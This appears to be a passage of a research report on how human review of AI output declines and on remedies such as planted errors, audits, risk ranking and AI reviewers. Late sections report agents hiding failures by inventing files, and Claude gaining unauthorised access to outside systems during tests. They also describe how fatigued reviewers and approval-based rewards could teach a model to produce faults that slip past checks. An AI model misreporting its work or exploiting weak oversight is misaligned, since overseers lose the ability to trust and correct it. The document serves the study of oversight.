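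Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013. If too much work was the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If clinicians were getting used to the alerts, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often over time.

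Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a visit, and 10 per cent less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders repeated something the software had already flagged for the same patient that year.

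Ignoring a repeated reminder can be sensible. A doctor who has already discussed a vaccine with a patient who doesn't want it learns nothing from seeing the same reminder again. Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance of reminders, not whether accepting them was right, so some of what looks like fatigue may be good judgement.

Surprisingly, acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, whereas students in the three-week trial of security warnings refused fewer and fewer risky apps. This may be because a medical reminder concerns a particular patient, so it can contain something new each time, unlike a fixed banner about AI errors. Or these clinicians may already have been so used to alerts that they gave new ones a low but stable level of attention from the start. Either way, people's responses to a repeated message do not necessarily keep declining.

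The study also differs from AI review in that its software pointed out possible problems with what the doctor was doing, whereas a reviewer of AI output has to find problems unprompted.

Doctors who use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, must correct the draft and sign it. Tracking how much the same doctors edit their drafts from month to month would be a nearly ideal way to study whether checking declines, but little evidence of this kind has been published. Even then, fewer edits could mean that the scribe had improved, that it had adapted to the doctor's preferred wording, or that the doctor had stopped reading the drafts.

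In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a set of AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. They sent somewhat more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged, so they must have edited roughly another quarter without correcting the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how well its doctors catch errors.

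The experiment shows that professional duty and medical training don't guarantee a high catch rate. It took place in a single session, so it can't show whether doctors get worse over time.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks duties to check can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions and made two connected objections. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart.

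The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safer than it is. An agency criticized for using an unreliable algorithm can answer that a person always makes the final decision, and keep using it. When something goes wrong, that person is the obvious one to blame, even though others built and chose the system and set each reviewer's caseload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

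Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe and allows doctors two minutes to check each note. One doctor misses a wrong dose, and it harms a patient. Because the doctor signed the note, an inquiry may blame the accident on that doctor's carelessness, although no doctor could have checked every note properly in the time allowed.

One argument for keeping the duty to check is that someone has to be responsible, and without the duty everyone could more easily blame the software. American courts have used lawyers' duty to check to prevent this. Vaquill describes a 2026 case, *Farris*, in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the established legal research service Westlaw. The court said that the risk of errors remains even when the tool comes from a trusted provider.

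Courts can also enforce the duty. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment, typically about $3,000 but in one case more than $110,000. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another 2026 case, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. So sanctions can also encourage people to report their mistakes.

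It is harder to tell whether penalties make lawyers check more. In laboratory studies, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy, and the risk of suspension probably affects at least some lawyers. But cases of lawyers failing to check AI output rose steeply after the first well-known fines in 2023, and without knowing how often lawyers used AI, we can't tell how many more cases there would have been without penalties.

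The reply to Green is strongest when the reviewer can realistically check the output. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and has little excuse for not doing so. The reply is much weaker when the fault is hard to recognise or the employer doesn't allow enough time, because the threat of a penalty doesn't help reviewers find faults they have no means of noticing.

Green's alternative would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review before adopting it. An employer could accept that burden and still hold reviewers to their duty. But if a hospital ran Biro's test on its own doctors and found that they missed two thirds of the errors, it could no longer claim that their signatures made the drafts safe.

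## Measures meant to keep reviewers alert

Planting known errors in the work makes faults more common and lets reviewers learn which ones they missed, which a written rule doesn't do. Airports have used this method for years to keep screeners searching for bombs, which they almost never encounter. Other measures have been proposed for AI review, but few have much evidence behind them.

### Fake threats at the airport

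Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of these X-rays. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

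The software also records every miss. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. The US Transportation Security Administration wrote on a web page titled *Threat Image Projection* that the fake images keep its officers "focused and attentive".

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores reflect real ability. They analysed about 1.2 million fake images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which someone tried to get a real prohibited item past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake images also caught more real items. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones, so a screener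 who scores 90 per cent probably misses more than one real threat in ten.

Unlike the logs of code reviews, these records show how often people caught known faults over years of ordinary work, and the catch rate rose. Experience or better training may explain the rise, but screeners may also have remembered the fake images. Each type of X-ray machine drew on a library of about 1,000 of them, and the airport replaced as few as 10 per cent a year. No comparison group worked without fake images, so the records can't show that the images kept anyone alert.

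Some fake images are easy to recognise as fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) estimates, from 51 screeners' ratings of 600 fake images, that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener can catch such an image without being good at finding hidden weapons. Planted errors in AI drafts could have the same weakness. If a manager plants an error by changing one figure in a report, the total may no longer add up, whereas an AI system's own mistakes may be consistent with the rest of the report.

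### Do planted errors improve detection?

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had already shown that people often miss rare tools in luggage-like pictures, tested seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It interrupted a long search, in which targets were rare and people got no feedback, with a burst of pictures in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This remedy also led to more false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, which is a bad sign for software that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds.

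Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the burst experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on those displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the extra displays came in one burst or were scattered through the session. Scattering them is more practical at work because it interrupts people only briefly and gives a running measure of their performance.

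When students had to look for both Ts and Os but researchers planted only one of the letters, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students suggests why. Planted targets raised the catch rate from 68 to 76 per cent, but the students inspected about 17 of the 24 items before giving up either way. They had learned to look first at items resembling the letter planted most often.

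A software team that plants only invented package names may therefore end up with reviewers who spot those but still miss absent permission checks. It would do better to copy the kinds of fault that have got past its reviewers. The copies needn't be exact, since the planted guns and knives in Wolfe's experiment were different from the ones people had to find in the rest of the search.

It isn't clear whether planted targets make people better at detection or just more willing to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), who combine the results of earlier experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, favour the second explanation. Becker and colleagues argue that detection improved, because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were so rare that an increase would have been hard to see. If students' false-alarm rate started at 1 per cent, a change in willingness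 large enough to raise the catch rate from 68 to 76 per cent would raise false alarms only to about 1.8 per cent. Either change would help an organisation that loses far more from a missed fault than from a false alarm.

Caruso and colleagues also found that when people got feedback on every item, the rarity of targets had a larger effect on how willing they were to report one. Constant feedback may teach people faster that there is usually nothing to find. If so, telling reviewers the result of every review could backfire when nearly all outputs are sound, and it may be better to tell them only about the faults they missed.

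The benefit is also likely to be smaller in workplaces than in the laboratory, because workplaces plant fewer errors. Becker's scattered targets raised the share of displays containing a T from 10 to 25 per cent, while the airport in Buser's study aimed to put fake threats in 2.9 per cent of images. Even frequent threats don't guarantee good detection. In a simulated surveillance task described by Carnegie Mellon University, people missed about 45 per cent of threats when 2 appeared in two hours, and 25 per cent when 25 appeared.

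Adding a second reviewer may work as well as planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But paying two people to review everything is expensive.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

A team can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers missed. Suppose the team plants 20 errors in a month's AI output. The reviewers catch 8 of them, or 40 per cent, and also find 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 40 per cent of all the real errors, so there were about 12 / 0.4 = 30 and the reviewers missed about 18.

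This estimate is rough, because catching 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 22 to 61 per cent, which would mean between 20 and 55 real errors. It also depends on the planted errors being realistic. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of real errors, there were 60 and they missed 48. The airport's screeners did worse on real items than on fake ones, so a team should suspect that its estimate is too low.

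A team needs roughly 80 planted errors in each of two periods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40 to 20 per cent. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 20 outputs a day will take 200 working days to see 80. Ten reviewers together will take 20 days, so the method works much better for monitoring a team than an individual.

Airports also need many fake images to score a screener reliably. Buser and colleagues found that scores reached minimum acceptable reliability with about 100 images per screener, as long as the images weren't too easy. Scores reliable enough to justify consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, required 159 to 324 images.

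Planted errors could also give reviewers a reason to keep checking as AI improves. Suppose again that a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all faults. If 2 per cent of outputs contain a planted error and the reviewer loses 500 minutes for each one missed, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 minutes, the same time it takes. This would be true even if the AI never made a mistake, because the organisation decides how many errors to plant. But 500 minutes is about a working day of compulsory retraining for every miss, which reviewers would understandably resent.

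Someone also has to write convincing errors and make sure none reaches a customer. Airport software can simply delete the fake gun, but colleagues may build on planted faulty code before anyone removes it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list planted errors among many proposed safeguards. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that a score can stop being a good measure once people work to improve it.

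### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos helped introduce this method to research on AI advice in 2021, as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, a term they took from medicine. In their experiment with 199 people, some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some saw it only if they asked. Taken as a group, these participants relied less on wrong advice than people who were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

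Later results have been less encouraging. Making their own judgment first did not help the physicians whose heart-sound AI got worse. In the experiment with law school questions, everyone answered alone first, but people still often gave up their answer for wrong advice.

An organisation could make better use of reviewers' first answers by sending every disagreement with the AI to a second person. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 per cent right, while the reviewer gets 80 per cent right and makes unrelated mistakes. The reviewer will disagree with 80 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and 180 of its 900 right ones. The second person then examines 260 cases, and the AI is wrong in 31 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000. This would catch most of the errors, but the first reviewer has to answer every question from scratch, so the AI saves no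 work.

Reviewers of long drafts or programs can't produce their own version first, but they could write down what the result should do before they open it. For example, someone reviewing the billing program that ignored refunds could have noted that a charge and an equal refund must add up to zero. The experiments on judging first don't show whether this works, because they used short questions with clear answers.

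Asking a different question may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the extra misses that usually occur when targets are rare. However, people had to pick an item even when there was no target. When other researchers added a yes-or-no question about the chosen item, the extra misses returned.

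Requiring reviewers to flag something every time would be unworkable at an airport, where staff would have to search every bag, but it might suit AI review much better. A reviewer who has to name the most doubtful claim in a draft must read the draft to choose it, and can often look it up in a few minutes.

### Breaks, rotation and pace

Screeners at European airports may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a 10-minute break or switch to another task. Buser (2023) argues in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that this limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

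Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour, either with a break every 20 minutes or without breaks. Detection did not decline in either group, and breaks did not affect it. Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. That is reason enough to offer breaks, and distress might also harm performance over a longer period.

The experiment also provides some evidence about what instructions can do. The researchers told screeners beforehand whether one image in eight or one in two would contain a threat, but screeners still needed the first 20 minutes of work to fully adjust how readily they reported one. Buser concludes that they had to experience the rate. Similarly, a rule that tells reviewers to expect faults may influence them less than the long run of sound outputs they then see.

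Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month study at an airport where some screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. The share of fake threats that screeners caught fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes, with the catch rate falling by 2 percentage points only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute. Neither result proves that the pace caused the decline, because busy periods may differ in other ways. But together they suggest that employers should worry more about how fast people review than about whether they stop every 20 minutes.

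Limiting the pace of review takes many reviewers when an AI system produces work quickly. Suppose agents submit 100 code changes a day, a careful review takes 20 minutes, and each programmer can spend four hours a day reviewing. Each programmer can review 12 changes a day, so the team needs nine reviewers or fewer changes. If it only sets a limit, the queue will grow until someone starts approving changes unread.

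There is little direct evidence from AI review on rotation or most other recommended changes to working routines. Mitchell and colleagues propose alternating between work with and without AI, practising regularly without it, sharing long-running tasks across shifts and dropping targets that reward volume. They draw on research into fatigue and loss of skill but do not test the proposals. They point out that breaks and rotation don't rely on reviewers noticing their own decline. This is an advantage because many of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident in their work.

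Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get faster or reviewers disagree with the agent less often. Employers can easily measure both, but both would also change if the agent improved. Employers can therefore use these measures to decide where to plant errors or audit approved work, but not to judge who has become careless.

### Making people explain what they approved

A reviewer who takes regular breaks and keeps a sensible pace can still approve work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this. They designed the audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, where a flaw in the research could end up in the next model.

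An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The work may combine hundreds of saved code changes or agent runs. The auditor studies the code and records without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that they have little time to cram. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

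Someone in the group must be able to answer each important question, but no one person has to know everything. The group needs to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, because researchers in the field don't know.

The group passes, passes with conditions or fails, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the group has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. The group can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which is meant to discourage both cheating and scapegoating.

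The auditors examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all pieces of work would fail, and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for three levels of certainty.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
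| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget, and it would almost certainly reveal a company where 25 per cent of the work would fail. A single failure doesn't show that the rate is that high, because 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance of finding a failure even if only 5 per cent of the work would fail. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If auditors overlooked a fifth of the failures, 17 audits would still have about a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one at the 25 per cent rate.

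Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful throughout the year. The laboratory experiments on accountability give this some support. An audit that can stop a release is also a more believable threat than an unenforced policy.

The audit proposal's main weakness is that no company has tried it, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. Passing an audit also doesn't prove the work is free of faults, because someone can explain a program's design correctly and still miss an error in it. Auditors need about as much expertise as the people they question, and few such auditors are available. If the company pays them or controls their access, they also have a reason to be lenient. An ordinary software team could more easily pick one approved change a week and ask the reviewer to explain it to a colleague, but that version is untested too.

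### Showing people fewer, weightier decisions

Software could also rank outputs by risk, so that people examine the riskiest ones closely and the rest go through with automatic checks or none. Mitchell and colleagues propose several versions of this, in which an organisation defines which actions an agent may take alone, requires explicit verification before consequential ones, or groups related actions so that a person can judge them together. The evidence for these proposals is indirect, such as the finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

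An invented example shows the potential benefit of ranking. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. A reviewer who skims them all catches 30 per cent of the faults, or 6. In the same time, the reviewer could examine the 100 top-ranked outputs carefully and catch 60 per cent of the faults among them. The number caught would then depend on how many of the 20 faults are in those 100.

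| Faults ranked among the riskiest 100 | Faults the reviewer catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 10 | About 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | About 4 | About 16 |

The ranking has to find at least half of the faults to match skimming everything. A good ranking may help more than the table suggests, because it also makes faults more common among the outputs people see. A reviewer has much more reason to keep looking when there are 16 faults in 100 outputs than when there are 20 in 1,000.

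A bad ranking is hard to notice because nobody looks at the outputs it marks as safe. The reviewer with only 6 faults in the pile may catch most of them and think the system is working well. The danger is greatest when the AI model that ranks the work is the same as, or similar to, the one that produced it, because a model that doesn't recognise its own mistake will probably rank that output as safe.

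One remedy is to audit a random sample of the low-ranked outputs, but the sample has to be large. In the worst case in the table, 14 of the 900 unseen outputs are faulty, or about 1.6 per cent. By the same formula as for comprehension audits, a reviewer who recognised every faulty output would have about a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50. A 95 per cent chance would require checking about 190, nearly twice as many as the reviewer was originally examining. An organisation could spread that work over several months, provided the AI system doesn't change during that time.

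The ranking should reflect how much harm a fault would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose a change to a payment system has a 1 per cent chance of a fault costing 100,000 dollars, and a change to an internal web page has a 10 per cent chance of one costing 500 dollars. The expected losses are 1,000 and 50 dollars, so the payment change deserves the reviewer's attention.

Ranking outputs by risk departs from a strict default distrust rule, since some outputs will go through without human review. An organisation using this approach should say so openly, because people who see a rule requiring human review will otherwise assume that somebody read everything.

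| Measure | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Laboratory experiments and four years of airport records | Help mainly with the kinds of error planted, and individuals see too few for a reliable score |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | People give up correct answers, and the AI saves little work |
| Naming the most doubtful point | Laboratory searches for rare targets | No test on AI output |
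| Regular breaks | Laboratory experiments, including one with professional screeners | Reduced screeners' distress but did not improve their detection |
| Limits on pace | Airport records | Busy periods may differ in other ways, and the limit requires more reviewers or less AI output |
| Rotation and practice without AI | Recommendations based on research into fatigue and skill | Unknown effect on people who review AI output |
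| Comprehension audits | A detailed proposal that no company has tried | People can understand work and still miss its faults |
| Ranking by risk | Proposals and indirect field evidence | Nobody sees the faults that the ranking marks as safe |

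## What declining human scrutiny means for scalable oversight

Planted errors, audits and rankings are all ways to get more from limited human attention. They address part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. The problem is most serious for companies that use AI to build better AI, because faults in the work can carry over into the next model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to detect such faults in the finished model, and that removing them requires retraining it.

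### Too much to read or too hard to judge

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition can include a shortage of time, but researchers have mostly worried about difficulty, such as a program too intricate for any reviewer to tell whether it is right. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how people can oversee very large volumes of AI output, and they expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before difficulty does.

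The evidence on reviewers is mostly about volume and attention. Anyone with basic Python skills could have found that the billing program in Dissanayake's experiment ignored refunds, given a few minutes and the right test, but nobody could check 500 such programs a day that way. The evidence is therefore relevant to a problem companies already have, but it is little help in judging whether people could supervise AI far more capable than themselves.

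The remedies also differ. An AI assistant that explains a hard proof makes the proof easier to judge, but gives a reviewer with a long queue more to read. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that no leading laboratory is known to use, in everyday production, the methods researchers have proposed for overseeing difficult work.

Reviewers who have too much AI output to check can, over time, also find it too hard to judge if, as Bainbridge warned, people who delegate a task lose the skill to judge it. Others may never gain that skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin found that using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. A reviewer who learned this way might miss a fault even with ample time to look for it.

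### Code that people no longer read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. People could still read all of that code. A slightly more informative figure is Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result, all of which the person could do without understanding the code.

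Some researchers say they now read little of the code that models write. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and worried that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

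These remarks come from a few people and were collected by researchers arguing for audits, so they can't show how common the habit is. But people rarely gain anything by admitting that they don't read their own code, so the admissions are fairly believable.

Code that nobody reads may still go through automatic tests and reviews. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where development is automated and people manage "by exception", looking only when something seems wrong. He says the company is moving towards the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents itself and hundreds or thousands run at once.

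Managing by exception spares people the long run of sound outputs that dulls their attention. Like ranking by risk, however, it departs from a strict rule of distrusting AI output by default, and people see only the faults that software flags.

### When approvals become rewards

AI developers commonly train models on human feedback about their outputs, which makes the kinds of output people prefer more likely. If reviewers become careless, their approvals can let faults through and also affect what the model learns.

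Suppose a developer gives the AI a reward of 1 for every approved output and 0 for every rejected one. With a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, a sound output earns 1 − *f* on average and a faulty one earns 1 − *c*. The advantage of sound work is

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *f*

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average reward for sound output | Average reward for faulty output | Advantage of sound output |
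|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 57 points |
| 14% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 11 points |
| 5% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2 points |

The table is an illustration and doesn't describe any real training run. It combines rates from different people doing different tasks. The catch rates come from the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment, from Anthropic's testers as a whole, and from those testers after 50 or more prompts. The false alarm rate is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work.

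An 11-point advantage still favours sound work, so an AI could learn the right lesson from careless reviewers if it had enough of their approvals. It would need many more than with a 57-point advantage, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from random variation in individual decisions. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, measuring the 11-point advantage with the same relative precision would take about 15 times as many reviews.

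The bigger danger is that another reward can outweigh a weak reward for sound work. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.2 for finishing quickly, and the agent can earn it only by skipping a step, which leaves a fault. With the careful reviewers, the hasty output earns 0.60 on average and the sound one 0.97. With a catch rate of 14 per cent, the hasty output earns 1.06, so training would now favour skipping the step, even though the bonus is unchanged and nobody need have intended this result.

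Reviewers also don't catch all faults equally well. If 50 outputs have glaring faults that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and another 50 have subtle faults that they catch 10 per cent of the time, they will catch half of the faulty outputs overall. Training on their approvals mainly discourages the glaring faults. If it eliminates 40 of those and only 5 of the subtle ones, reviewers will catch about a quarter of the 55 that remain, even though they are as careful as before.

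The AI has still improved in this example, since about 42 faults get through instead of 50. But the reviewers are even less likely to notice the faults that remain, and the improvement looks greater to them than it is because they now find 13 or 14 faults, down from 50.

### A loop that nobody has seen whole

Mitchell and colleagues describe how these effects could reinforce each other. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, accepting any explanation that reads well. The developer treats the approvals as evidence of success and trains the system on them. The system learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the next overseer's judgement. They call this a potential loop, and the evidence is stronger for some of its links than for others.

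Results from Anthropic's testers and from the reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues are reasonable evidence that people become more willing to approve AI output. However, a different mix of people could explain the first result, and better code could explain the second.

It is less clear whether these approvals are used in training. Mitchell and colleagues say that companies often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. But evaluating a product this way is different from rewarding a model each time a user clicks "approve" on a permission prompt, which no company is known to have done. A developer could instead train on the judgements of a few careful, paid experts, and ordinary users' fatigue would then hardly matter.

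The evidence that people reward the wrong qualities comes mainly from chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred flattering models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found real conversations with Claude that users rated favorably even as their beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. Training on those ratings would encourage the drift. This makes the loop plausible for agents, but people have more chances to discover a mistake when reviewing code than in a pleasant conversation, because the program may stop working.

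Researchers have also seen agents hide failures by inventing files or quietly substituting one source for another. The loop would encourage this kind of behaviour, but lax approvals may not have caused it, since an agent trained only on automatic tests could also learn to hide failures.

Some evidence supports the last link, from polished output to weaker scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Nobody has followed one system through the whole cycle and shown that worse reviewing produced a model that was harder to review.

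Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for the loop by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They would let a developer train on approvals only if the developer also audits them against an independent measure of how well people are checking. Planted errors could provide that measure. For example, a developer could ignore approvals from any session in which the reviewer missed a planted error, though this would discard a lot of data.

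Developers are also moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. Tired people would then no longer supply the rewards, but it is unclear whether an AI system can be trusted to judge the work instead.

### Giving the checks to AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and can read everything. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check stopped 89 per cent of them, while people stopped 14 per cent. For routine checks with a clear standard, such as whether a command deletes files or a package exists, relying on people alone is hard to justify.

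There are also too many transcripts for any human team to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company ran a simple scan of 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had done) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken one person about 450 working years.

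An earlier search shows that a reviewer that doesn't tire can still miss incidents. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and it contained a fourth incident. Reading the other transcripts more carefully wouldn't have revealed it.

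The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47 per cent. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

Using Claude to review Claude adds the risk of shared blind spots. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, 10 per cent get past both. Most real cases probably fall in between. A reviewer from another company's model family might make less similar mistakes, though models trained on much the same text could still share some.

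This arrangement still needs people, because someone has to decide whether to trust the AI reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the AI reviewer catches 45. If it raises no false alarms, the 955 outputs it passes contain 5 faults, so a person who checks them will encounter a fault about once in 190 outputs instead of once in 20. That person has much less reason to look. Even so, letting 5 faults through is far better than letting through 30, as a human reviewer who caught 40 per cent would. An organisation can reasonably accept this trade-off if it has measured the AI reviewer's catch rate and keeps measuring it.

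### Work without an answer key

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs are faulty. AI systems can already do useful safety work where such an answer key exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems in other models, including deception and flattery. Each attempt could be scored on public benchmarks, and the agents' best training methods significantly reduced the problems.

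Many safety questions have no such score. To find out how well AI handles these, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

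The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time, while most models did about as well as a coin toss. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have chosen it 77 per cent of the time.

The best model's score of 60 per cent may overstate its ability. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If a dozen models had all guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at working as agents but scored near chance, so doing well at other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of research.

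Models may be able to do better. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it, which seems like a mistake developers could correct.

The test also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only about 53 per cent of the time, so the 77 per cent applies to a selected set of easier cases. A model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly, and a laboratory would have no way to recognise that its judgement was better, which is the original problem of scalable oversight. For now, laboratories have much better grounds for letting AI check whether a program meets its specification than for letting it decide whether a safety argument is convincing.

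### An outside check on the checkers

AI labs also have to judge whether their own review systems are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers pull request reviews, software that blocks actions, and automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

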